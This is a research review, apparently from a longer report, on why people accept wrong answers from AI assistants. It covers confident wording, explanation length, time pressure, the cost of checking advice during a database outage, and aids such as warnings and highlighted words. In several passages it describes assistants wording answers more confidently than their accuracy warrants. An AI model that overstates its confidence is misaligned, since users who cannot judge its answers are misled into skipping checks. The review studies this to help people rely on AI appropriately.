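To separate a sound default from insensitivity to context, a researcher needs some cases where the default is right and others where a changed fact makes it wrong, as in the change-one-fact test. Suppose the common tool is right in 80 of 100 cases and another tool in the other 20:

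| Assistant | Recommends the common tool | Right when the common tool is best | Right when the other tool is best | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92 |

Assistants A and B are equally accurate, but A's recommendations don't depend on the facts of the case, while B often departs from the default for no good reason. B and C recommend the common tool equally often, but C recommends it in the right cases much more often. These differences appear only in the two middle columns, and none of the studies of default tools described here reports both. Twist and colleagues' language projects come closest, but they cover only cases where the default is a poor choice.

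Supplying context has helped a great deal in some studies and little in others. When the four planning models were given every fact, their first plans couldn't be carried out on 5% to 28% of tasks, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask for them. Zhu and colleagues' written rule worked in nearly every trial, but the extra information about companies had only a limited effect on the strategic advice. A plausible explanation is that context works best when it rules out an option or states which consideration takes priority, whereas a general description leaves the model to work out what follows from it.

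For the connection-pool question, the engineer would write "the database accepts 300 connections in total, shared by four instances" instead of describing the company and its traffic. But an engineer who knows that this fact decides the answer has already done much of the diagnosis.

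## Why do people accept a confident answer?

People often accept a wrong answer, even when they aren't rushed, because they can't tell from reading it that it is wrong. Ulmer and colleagues, drawing on research into human conversation, write that listeners judge a claim by how plausible it is and how reliable its source seems. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject can't easily judge plausibility, so they have to rely on the assistant's reputation and on visible features of the answer, such as its length and wording, which are weak guides to whether it is right.

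Most of the evidence comes from lay participants who answered quiz questions, solved puzzles or played games for small sums. Only two of the experiments below used programming tasks.

### Length and detail

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants, all lay people living in the United States, each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its answer and which users normally don't see.

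The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o, where 0.5 is chance. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. So the models' calculations contained useful information about likely errors, but little of it reached the participants. Participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were, at least on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose a set of questions on which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

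A second experiment varied the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. But there was no meaningful difference in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

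Length is a better sign that an answer is well informed when a person wrote it. A colleague who sends three paragraphs about a fault has probably spent some time on it. A model can produce that much text in seconds, whether or not it has any facts about the fault.

Comments, the notes in code that explain what it does, are a similar cue for programmers. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked 173 people with JavaScript experience, just under half of them IT professionals, to solve a short programming problem alone. Each participant then received a ChatGPT solution, with or without comments, and had up to ten minutes to revise their own. Those who got comments copied more of the solution. ChatGPT's solutions were all correct, so copying them was not over-reliance, and comments do help people understand code. But Li and colleagues cite research in which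 even poor comments made code seem more readable, so comments might also make people more likely to accept faulty code.

### Assured wording

People take notice when a model hedges. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were most confident when the answer began "I am sure", less so with "I am somewhat sure" and least with "I am not sure". In an analysis of only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Assured wording would therefore be a useful cue if assistants used it only when they were likely to be right.

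*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested when people choose to rely on a model's reply. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of the reply, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The answer was hidden, so the wording was the only part of the reply that could influence their choice. The study recruited 45 bilingual people per language, and each answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language.

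On average, participants relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time. Rathi and colleagues multiplied each language's rate by the share of a model's strongly worded answers that were wrong on a separate set of exam questions. For GPT-4o, the results were:

| Language | Reliance on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
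| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The product estimates how often someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. In practice, they would see the answer and reject some absurd ones. A reliance rate of 66% is also not excessive in itself, because almost nine in ten of the strongly worded English answers were right.

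Participants relied even more on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" than on answers with emphatic ones. People can therefore trust an assistant too much even if it never writes "definitely", and only a hedge lowers that trust. Hedges can also become less effective. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Readers who expect hedging as a matter of politeness have less reason to treat it as a warning.

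### Advice that contradicts what people know

People also follow AI advice when they have other information to go on. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024). *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023), an earlier outline by the same team, describes the game. One player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to a second player, which triples it. The second player then returns half of the tripled sum or keeps everything. A first player who hands over the money gets back either 1.5 times the stake or nothing, so doing so pays on average only if the second player is more than two-thirds likely to return half.

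In one round of a two-player game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, the first player received advice based on the second player's earlier decisions, labelled as coming from either an AI or an expert. If the second player had kept everything in four of five earlier rounds, for example, advice to hand over the money would contradict that record. The researchers found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it against both the available information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and had undesired effects on others.

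The researchers treat following such advice as overtrust because players received it only once and so had no experience to suggest that it was better than their own judgement. But players also had no evidence that it was worse, and some may have reasonably guessed that a model could detect a pattern they had missed.

No one seems to have published a direct replication, but a related experiment casts doubt on how much the AI label matters. *Replication Report* recalculated the results of a 2024 study by Leib and colleagues from the original data. It found that advice encouraging dishonesty increased dishonesty by about 15%, and that telling people whether a human or an AI had written the advice made no difference. The tasks differ too much for one result to refute the other.

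People's expectations of AI may matter more than the label. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read game-show transcripts and tried to spot lies. Those who relied on a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected too much of it. Their performance recovered once they were told how accurate the adviser was.

AI advice can also make people less likely to say "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 lay participants. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose a model that nearly always got them wrong. In the first two experiments, participants declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time without AI, but only 6% and 3%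 of the time when they could consult the model.

Among participants who weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers with wrong ones, as well as supplying answers where participants had none. In one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Small payments helped only a little. When the advice appeared automatically and participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they declined to answer 7% of the time, compared with 39% without AI.

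Saying "I don't know" often leads an engineer to open the log or call a colleague. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond. However, they didn't vary how fluent the answers were, and they accept that trust in AI or a wish to avoid effort could also explain the result. They also didn't test whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses by the same amount.

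### Expertise

There is little evidence that knowing the subject protects engineers from accepting wrong answers, although it should help them judge whether an answer is plausible. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, comments increased copying regardless of the programmers' expertise, and attitudes towards AI made no measurable difference either. But expertise was largely self-rated and none of the solutions were wrong, so the experiment can't show whether experts would have spotted an error.

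Knowing how assistants fail appears to help people reject bad advice. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) gave people good or bad AI advice in an online programming experiment. The registered plan, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, describes the kind of error involved, in which an assistant that has not seen a data file suggests likely column names that may not exist. People who knew more about AI took less advice of both kinds, especially bad advice.

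The difficulty of the decision also seems to matter. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024) that explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. In *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (2024), people relied on AI appropriately when a decision took little mental effort and tended to over-rely on it when a decision took a lot.

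Engineers probably accept bad recommendations more readily outside their own speciality. A database administrator who reads "raise the limit to 200 connections per instance" will probably ask how many connections the database accepts. A mobile developer covering the on-call shift may see only that the advice fits the error message. However, none of these studies compares the same engineers inside and outside their speciality.

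The lay participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had no relevant expertise, and they chose the model's answer to exam questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time. The model was right on 39% of those questions, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

### Good reasons to trust, and good advice rejected

Following an assistant can be sensible even for someone who can't spot its errors. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that they had secretly set to answer correctly or incorrectly. In the first experiment, which had no time pressure, participants who consulted the chatbot followed over 90% of its correct advice and about 80% of its incorrect advice, Shaw told PsyPost.

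Even so, the chatbot could help on average. Accuracy was about 46% without it, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. If it is right with probability r, the average change in accuracy is 25r − 15(1 − r) percentage points, which is positive when r is above 37.5%. This assumes that people would follow a more or less accurate chatbot at the same rates. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about the research, also says that deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

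People also give good advice too little weight. In older research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although averaging the two estimates would have been more accurate. An engineer who expects a database migration to take 30 minutes, and whose adviser expects 60, would plan for 40 minutes instead of the average, 45. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that people who are confident in their own skills may ignore AI advice even when the system is demonstrably reliable.

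After seeing an assistant make a mistake, people can go from relying on it too much to relying on it too little. Research reviewed in the plan for the programming experiment found that people who see an algorithm err may lose more faith in it than in a human adviser who errs. Ulmer and colleagues report that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge is more resilient. An engineer who has seen an assistant be confidently wrong may therefore ignore a later diagnosis that is correct.

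### Why rare errors are harder to notice

People scrutinise automated aids less as their trust grows, according to research on automation that Marcoccia and colleagues cite. This can be reasonable when an aid has a good record. In the earlier example of a five-minute check and a two-hour outage, skipping the check saves time on average if the advice is right 98% of the time, but an engineer who always skips it will miss the errors in the other 2% of cases.

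An engineer who stays alert still faces a problem, because most suspicions about an accurate assistant are false alarms. Suppose an engineer finds 70% of wrong answers suspicious, and also 20% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| Assistant's accuracy | Wrong answers | Suspicious and wrong | Suspicious but right | Suspicions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 280 | 120 | 70% |
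| 98% | 20 | 14 | 196 | 7% |

Following up a suspicion usually reveals an error with the weaker assistant but does so only about once in 15 times with the better one, so the engineer may well learn to ignore suspicions. The remaining errors may also look less suspicious than before, if improvements to the assistant removed the obvious ones first.

Less checking can cancel much of the benefit of greater accuracy. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, 90% of them right, and an engineer checks them all. If checking catches 80% of errors, 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations get through. A better assistant that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 wrong recommendations, but if the engineer checks just 100 of the 1,000, about 18 of the wrong ones get through.

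A short run of successes is also weak evidence of high accuracy. An assistant that is right 98% of the time has a 67% chance of getting 20 independent recommendations right in a row, but one that is right only 90% of the time has a 12% chance. If those 20 recommendations were all about Python syntax, they are little help in judging the assistant's advice on a database's connection limit.

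## What does time pressure change?

In several experiments, people under time pressure followed wrong advice more often, particularly when they saw the advice before forming a view. Others found no increase, and in one, people with less time to reconsider followed the AI less. AI advice also tends to help more when time is short, because people working alone do worse. None of the experiments below used an engineering task, so they are a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

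### Puzzles with and without a timer

The most detailed evidence on time pressure and over-reliance comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle showed an alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines, so everything needed for the answer was on the screen. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best medicine scored 0.5 and the others scored 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It also named a symptom that supported its choice.

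In the larger of two studies, 316 people solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Some saw no clock. Others saw one countdown for the whole session and another that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time ran out, although they could still answer. The researchers also varied when people saw the advice:

| Group | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
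|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Random mix of the three | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed. When the advice came with the puzzle, the timer raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.008). When people had to answer before seeing the advice, it rose less, from 36% to 44%, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as marginal. In the mixed group, over-reliance was slightly lower with the timer.

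The group that saw the advice first scored only 0.03 points less per puzzle under the timer, despite following bad advice much more often. Only four in ten recommendations were wrong or second-best, so following them 18 percentage points more often meant about seven more followed per 100 puzzles, and the second-best ones still earned half a point. People without advice scored 0.15 points less under the timer. The timer therefore increased the harm from bad recommendations, but it also raised the average advantage of having advice from 0.11 points to 0.23.

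Showing the advice first was also fastest under the timer. Dividing each group's average score by its average time gives roughly 1.1 points a minute with advice first, 0.8 with advice second and 0.7 with none. A wrong answer in this measure is only a missed point, but an engineer's wrong change can do far more damage than a right one does good. When that is the case, showing the advice second may be better because it led to less over-reliance, even though it was slower.

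The earlier study, with 159 people, did not find the main effect. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. When advice came first, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under the timer kept working at much the same pace once it was gone, so the untimed blocks were not a fair comparison. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result, but the larger study, which they designed to avoid the problem, did find the effect. If the habit also persists at work, an engineer might go on accepting advice quickly for a while after an outage ends.

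Some people were consistently more prone to over-reliance than others. Participants in the more reliant half during the first ten minutes tended to be in it during the last ten. The less reliant half scored higher than both the AI alone and the people without advice, even under the timer. The more reliant half, under the timer, beat only the people without advice. Part of this difference is true by definition, since people who follow bad advice less often will tend to score higher. But the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on their last ten. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would over-rely.

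### Experts with ten seconds

Experienced professionals also rely slightly more on advice under time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

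The researchers measured what fraction of the way the final estimate moved from the person's first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who moved from 40% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% gave the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. People with more professional experience gave the advice less weight. Some of the increase may be noise, because hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, and this measure counts any variation as a response to the advice.

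The experts abandoned correct judgements no more often with the countdown than without it. One common genetic test requires at least 25% of the cells to be tumour cells. In 19 of 280 timed cases and 19 of 280 untimed ones (7% of each), an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of this threshold, but their final estimate, made after seeing a wrong AI estimate, was on the wrong side. The average error in those cases was larger under the countdown (28 percentage points against 19), but this is weak evidence because there were so few cases.

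As in the puzzles, the AI helped on average. Working alone, the experts were off by 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. The countdown seems to have increased their error less when they had the AI, although the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a separate analysis of the same experiment, examines the tendency to trust a wrong AI estimate more because it resembles one's own wrong estimate. The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen this tendency, but it seemed to weaken it, even though overall reliance rose. Perhaps people in a hurry follow advice without comparing it as closely with what they already think. That would make them less prone to false reassurance, but also less likely to notice when the advice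 contradicts something they know.

### When less time means less reliance

An engineer can run short of time before forming a view or while weighing the assistant's answer, and the effects may differ. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) varied the two periods separately. Participants solved spatial puzzles or estimated quantities, giving a first answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and a final answer afterwards. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final answer. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task.

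One interpretation is that people in a hurry fall back on whatever answer they already have. They keep their own if they have committed to one, and take the AI's if it is the only one in front of them. This fits the sharp rise in over-reliance among the puzzle-solvers who saw the advice first. It fits less well with those who answered first, whose over-reliance rose slightly under the timer. But their timers covered both periods, so the results don't directly contradict those of Cao and colleagues.

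Following advice less often isn't necessarily an improvement, because people may be rejecting good advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) measured both how often people rejected good advice and how often they followed bad advice. The study asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict, which was right for half of the reviews, and could then change their answers. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw highlighted words or an explanation written by ChatGPT.

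Every participant worked under three kinds of pressure. In the baseline, a right answer earned a 50-cent bonus. In another condition, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, a right answer earned the bonus only if it was given within 30 seconds.

With the time limit, people who saw ChatGPT's explanations became significantly worse at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The group with highlighted words also did worse on both, though less clearly. They became worse at telling when to rely on the AI, rather than simply relying on it more or less. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

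People took only 20 seconds per review with a 30-second limit, compared with about 30 seconds in the other two conditions. A visible clock can evidently make people hurry more than the deadline requires. A running timer on an incident dashboard might likewise rush an engineer who has enough time for a check, though no one seems to have tested this.

When people risked losing money, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Compared with the baseline, they accepted more right advice when shown highlighted words, but accepted less right advice and rejected less wrong advice when shown ChatGPT's explanations. High stakes may therefore make an engineer more careful without improving the decision, at least when the task provides little information. This task was so close to guesswork that more thought could not have helped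 much. With a database fault, by contrast, ten more minutes reading the logs may reveal the cause.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) found no detectable effect of time pressure on how often people chose to launch simulated drone attacks. The participants, 36 Belgian military cadets and officers, had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation. The scenario affected how often they attacked, but the AI had no detectable effect. The study doesn't rule out that time pressure increases over-reliance, because the analysis didn't measure how often people followed wrong recommendations.

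Participants did feel slightly less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time, though their ratings stayed high. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4 seconds.

Earlier research on automated aids is also divided. Salatino and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people choosing between unmanned vehicles detected fewer of the automated adviser's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of shoppers' price judgements in which time pressure did not change how strongly people clung to an initial figure. The two papers also describe a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey differently. In that study, people screened X-rays of luggage with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence of reduced reliance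 under time pressure, while Salatino and colleagues emphasise that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Both can be true if people followed the aid less overall but still followed it too often when it was wrong.

### Early or late access to a chatbot

The experiments described so far gave people a single recommendation to accept or reject. Engineers also use assistants for longer work, such as reading through outage records or comparing two designs, and they have to decide when to use the assistant. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested this with 393 people in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*.

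Participants played city council members and wrote an essay explaining whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the water supply. They had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and either 10 or 30 minutes. Pilot studies had suggested that people would normally need about 20. The chatbot, based on GPT-4o, had all seven documents. Depending on their group, participants could use it for the first third of the time, throughout, for the final third or not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of whether a source could be trusted, and lost points for invented facts, writing errors and repetition.

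| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes | Gain from more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With 10 minutes, the two groups that had the chatbot from the start, one throughout and one only early on, wrote better essays than the group that got it only at the end. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither group did significantly better than the group with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but none of the differences between the four groups was significant. The extra time helped the two groups that started without the chatbot a great deal and the group with constant access modestly. The early-access group's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

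Zhi and colleagues conclude that early access improved performance under time pressure and impaired it when there was enough time. Their data strongly support the more general claim that the best moment for help depends on how much time there is. They show only a trend towards early access lowering the quality of essays written with enough time.

Other measures suggest how early access might do harm. With 30 minutes, people without the chatbot could later summarise an average of 2.99 of the seven documents, compared with 2.03 for those who had it throughout. They also correctly judged the trustworthiness of 44% of the documents, compared with 34% for those with the chatbot throughout. With the extra 20 minutes, the groups that started without the chatbot added about two arguments that it had not given them, while the groups that started with it added almost none.

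In the 30-minute condition, people who wrote alone before consulting the chatbot produced about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Some had argued only against the settlement, then added points in its favour after consulting the chatbot. In the 10-minute condition, 38% of people given the chatbot late said they couldn't use it effectively.

The researchers found no case in their tests and pilots where the chatbot misrepresented a document. The experiment therefore shows how starting from someone else's summary of the problem affects people, but it doesn't test how they respond to bad advice. If the chatbot had been wrong, people who had only 10 minutes and relied on it from the start might have had the most trouble noticing.

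If the results carry over to engineering, an engineer with ten minutes to restore a service should immediately ask the assistant to go through the logs. An engineer with a week to choose a database may do better to write down the requirements and a first choice before asking. Writing down the requirements before seeing the assistant's default suggestion also guards against the generic answers described earlier.

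There is much less evidence from real workplaces. Zhi and colleagues describe a survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. They also cite the survey, among other work, to support the point that people often work under time pressure from explicit deadlines or other people's expectations. A survey can't show whether confidence in the AI or reduced critical thinking came first. Trust may lead people to check less, or people who have no time to check may come to trust the tool because they seldom see it fail.

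### What a check costs during an outage

Skipping a check under time pressure isn't always a mistake, because delay also has a cost. In the example of the service short of database connections, the assistant recommends raising the limit to 200 connections per instance. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident and the timeouts are costing the company $2,000 a minute. If the change is wrong, it causes two more hours of outage, which cost $240,000. Reading the database's configuration, the monitoring data and the slow-query log would reveal 80% of wrong recommendations, but it takes 10 minutes, and that delay costs $20,000.

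The check is worth making if

p × s × L > c × m

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, s is the share of errors the check catches, L is the loss from a wrong change, c is the cost of a minute's delay and m is the length of the check in minutes.

| Chance that the advice is wrong | Loss from a wrong change | Average loss the check prevents | Cost of the check | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
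| 15% | $240,000 | $28,800 | $20,000 | Check first |
| 5% | $240,000 | $9,600 | $20,000 | Act first |
| 15% | $10,000 | $1,200 | $20,000 | Act first |

The break-even point is an error rate of 10.4%. If the assistant states 95% confidence but is wrong 15% of the time, an engineer who believes it will skip the check and lose an average of $8,800 each time. That overconfidence of 10 percentage points is modest compared with some of the gaps measured on hard tasks.

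The last row covers a change that the engineer can undo for $10,000, which is the cost of five more minutes of outage. Acting first is then much cheaper, because even if the advice were certain to be wrong, the check would prevent an average loss of only $8,000.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The recommended change, if right, would end the losses at once, so every minute of checking costs the full $2,000.
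- The $240,000 covers only the damage that a wrong change adds. The engineer has to spend time finding the right remedy whether or not the check takes place.
- The check never rejects good advice. If it wrongly rejected one right recommendation in ten, and each of those mistakes prolonged the outage by 30 minutes, it would cost another 0.85 × 0.1 × $60,000 = $5,100. The advantage of checking at a 15% error rate would shrink from $8,800 to $3,700.
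- Haste doesn't make the check worse. If a rushed engineer caught only half of the errors, the check would prevent a loss of $18,000 and would no longer pay for itself.
- The company cares about average losses. One that could not survive a $240,000 loss should check more readily.

The cost of a wrong change also includes losses that undoing it can't recover. An engineer can set the connection limit back to 50, but that won't bring back orders lost while the database was refusing connections. Rare disasters can also make up most of the average loss. Suppose 49 in 50 wrong changes cost $10,000 to undo, but the other one destroys data worth $10 million. The average loss from a wrong change is then $209,800. At a 15% error rate, the check prevents an average loss of about $25,200 per change, so it pays for itself again.

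A shorter check can be worthwhile when the full one isn't. Looking up the database's cap and multiplying 4 by 200 might take a minute, at a cost of $2,000. If this caught only half of wrong recommendations, it would still prevent an average loss of $6,000 at the assistant's claimed 5% error rate. So the engineer should make the one-minute check even if the assistant's confidence is accurate.

### Short answers and fast answers

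Engineers under time pressure may also ask the assistant for a shorter answer ("one line only") or choose a faster setting. This could make the advice less accurate, but for engineering work that is largely an open question. The effect probably depends on what the assistant leaves out.

Asking a reasoning model for a short reply may shorten only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A model that doesn't reason separately has to work through the problem in its reply, so asking it for one line can remove steps that would have led to a better recommendation. A time limit can also stop an agent from collecting evidence, such as a log it would have opened next.

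The closest evidence comes from tests that varied reasoning effort, which affects how long a model works before answering. More effort generally improved calibration in the tests described earlier, but it made no clear difference to the pass rate in the live-repair test by Fu and colleagues. None of these tests varied the length of the answer, so they don't show what happens when an engineer asks for a brief reply.

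The arithmetic for checking an answer also applies to waiting for one. At $2,000 a minute, a slower setting that takes three more minutes costs $6,000. It is worth the wait only if it reduces the chance of a $240,000 error by at least 2.5 percentage points. Few engineers will know whether it does, and people seem to judge such trade-offs poorly. In *To Use or Not to Use*, an online experiment with 508 people, participants gave up on useful AI too early in some conditions and waited too long for it in others. They made similar errors when the researchers varied how often the AI was wrong.

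A short answer can also be as accurate as a long one but harder to check. For example, "Raise the limit to 200" leaves out the condition that the database must accept 800 connections. Adding length isn't enough, since longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. A one-sentence reply can still include evidence the engineer can check, such as "Roll back the last release, because the slow-query log shows a 4-second query that first appeared with it."

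## Which aids help people catch wrong advice?

Links to sources and highlights on doubtful figures have helped people reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice more often, at least when the doubtful fact was easy to check. Several other aids mainly made people less willing to follow any advice. Machine checks, such as asking a second model, catch some errors but miss many, because different models often make the same mistakes.

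An aid improves judgement if it widens the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose an engineer follows 80% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones, and a warning lowers both figures by 20 points. The engineer has become more cautious but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

### Warnings, highlighted words and withheld answers

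*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three aids in an online trial with 400 people. Participants answered two hard reasoning questions from a law-school entrance exam and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a warning that the assistant might not have complete information about their context and that they should verify its advice. A third saw the advice with red and pink highlights on words the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

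The table gives the results for the exam questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Aid | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | – |
| Warning | 71% | 44% | About the same |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | Longer |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | Longest |

Only the warning significantly improved the ratio between the two rates. The evidence is thin because the p-value was 0.04 with no correction for multiple comparisons, and the warning did not significantly improve the ratio on the bean task. The warning was also identical on right and wrong advice, so it could help only by prompting people to think. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. At Meta, an employee acted on wrong advice despite a footer labeling it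 as the output of an automated system.

Highlighting and withholding both made people follow wrong advice significantly less often. People also followed right advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. With highlighting, people followed wrong advice 18 points less often and right advice 14 points less often. If the drop for right advice is real, highlighting would improve decisions overall only if the advice was right less than 56% of the time. For withheld answers, the limit is 70%. These limits assume that rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, they rise to 93% and 96%.

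On the bean task, withholding the answer left people to finish the calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. People also took much longer.

A larger experiment, BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), shows that people can make worse decisions when an assistant withholds good advice. It tested 3,793 British and American adults on well-known biases. In one scenario, a taxi driver takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport and either has a smooth journey or gets stuck behind a truck. Without an assistant, people were 32 percentage points more likely to switch to the less reliable route after the delay than after the smooth journey. With an assistant that gave direct advice, the difference was 10 points, significantly smaller than with an assistant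 that only encouraged reflection.

Both assistants raised the median time for the whole survey from about six minutes to nearly ten. Without an assistant, 94% of people finished, compared with 70% with direct advice and 65% with the reflective version, and this uneven dropout makes the comparison less certain. Direct advice wasn't always better, and in a scenario about magazine subscriptions it made people more susceptible to a decoy offer.

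### Colour-coded confidence

Highlighting worked better when it marked a figure that people could look up. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. People using a language model averaged 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using an ordinary search engine, and were about as accurate on easy comparisons. On one comparison where the model tended to give a wrong measurement, 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users.

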